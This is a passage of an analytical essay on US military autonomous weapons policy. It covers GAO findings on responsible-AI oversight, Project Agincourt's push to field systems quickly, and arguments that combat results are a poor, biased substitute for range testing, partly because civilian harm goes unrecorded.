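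Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with 7% to 65% of all projects. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Identifying risks is also what a careful team should do. The worry is that the principles, which date from 2021, include monitoring, and finding repeated faults depends on it. However, the principles are guidance in a memo, so nobody has to follow them.

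The office that should help these teams had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that the department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing. The department had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ.

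### Letting combat decide

Defense Secretary Hegseth puts speed ahead of this kind of caution. In January 2026 he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users want. The arguments for early fielding and for a ban both start from the fact that tests cannot reproduce a war. According to the argument for early fielding, if only war can show how a weapon behaves in war, an army that waits for certainty will never field it, and its troops will fight with something worse. The army should therefore field new weapons quickly, keep those that work and improve them faster than the enemy can adapt.

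Ukraine is the usual example. When Russian jamming defeats a drone, Ukrainian makers have often changed its radio or software within weeks, and sometimes within days. A ten-month test campaign would make that impossible, and a drone that can't fly through the jamming is useless however well tested. But for most of the war, people have chosen the targets for most of these drones, so Ukraine's experience is better evidence about keeping drones in the air than about preventing software from attacking civilian vehicles.

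The United States is now building an organisation around this approach. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its tasks include a new way of buying weapons that links troops directly with makers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review. MeriTalk reported that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". They did not say in the letter when operational testing would begin.

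West and Strasiser also wrote that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper, and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. In that respect they are asking for more evidence than a traditional programme does, since a weapon there can pass its formal tests and still disappoint the troops. Competitions and exercises come before combat and can expose many faults without harming anyone. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of autonomous weapons before fielding, unless the Pentagon's revision has removed that requirement.

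The timetable leaves little room for long testing. The Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin work by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army separately wants to speed up work on several kinds of autonomous equipment, including artillery and combat vehicles, so that it can field them by the 2028 fiscal year. A joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment together, according to the National Law Review. A force eager to deploy a weapon would then also judge whether it is ready, unless the Pentagon's shrunken test office has enough staff to check.

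### What an army learns from its own attacks

Combat provides evidence that no test range can, because every launch happens in the actual conditions of use, including mud, tired crews and an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon. Testers usually have to guess those conditions, which they call the operational profile. If an army could find out what each munition hit, a few thousand launches would be the best available evidence about the weapon's failure rate in that war.

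The evidence would not transfer easily to another war. West and Strasiser themselves say that commanders in the Pacific and in Europe may need different mixes of technology. Frequent updates also split the evidence among software releases. If the army fires 1,000 munitions without a known error, but spreads them evenly over five releases, each release has only 200 launches, enough to show only that it fails less than about 1.5% of the time.

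The larger problem is that the army often won't know what it hit. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, and jamming may have cut its video link long before. Suppose the army launches 1,000 munitions, confirms that 600 hit enemy trucks and learns nothing about the other 400. If the missing cases resemble the known ones, the failure rate is below about one in 200. But the army will find it much harder to confirm an attack on a bus in a village behind enemy lines than one on a truck near its own troops, so the number of errors could be anywhere from none to 400.

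Even a thorough inquiry with cooperative witnesses can fail to explain why a weapon hit the wrong target. Scharre describes how a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003. Electromagnetic interference had probably created a false missile on the battery's radar. The operator brought the system to "ready", apparently unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The Patriot missile then hit the real aircraft nearby. Army investigators never established why, although they had access to the battery and its crew and knew which aircraft was missing. An army would rarely have that much information about a lorry hit on the enemy's side of the front.

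What an army counts also affects which weapons it buys. Suppose that for every 100 launches, one munition destroys 80 army trucks and one bus, while another destroys 88 trucks and six buses. An army that counts only destroyed trucks will buy more of the second. A maker can raise both numbers by lowering the attack threshold, so that the munition attacks more vehicles of every kind. If combat performance decides which weapons the Pentagon buys in large numbers, makers have a reason to do this unless someone also counts the buses. But the soldiers best placed to report a mistake may expect an investigation if they do.

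Serious faults show up sooner on a test range than in combat. If the munition fails once in 50 missions, a range that runs ten trials a day will see the first failure after five days on average, and nobody will be hurt. An army that fires 500 a month in combat, and learns of one error in five, will wait about two weeks for the first report. By then, the munition will have made five unintended engagements on average. Combat can still reveal faults that no range would, which is a reason to monitor the munition closely in combat but not to test it less beforehand.

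Early fielding also shifts the risk to other people. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, doctors record what happens to them, and an independent board can stop the trial. The people near the munition's targets have not agreed to the risk, and may not know that the weapon is still unproven. If it kills them by mistake, the army may never find out. Soldiers who fight without the new weapon also face danger, and a commander owes them protection. But if the army counts the soldiers saved by early fielding and leaves out civilians whose deaths nobody recorded, the comparison will be biased towards early fielding.
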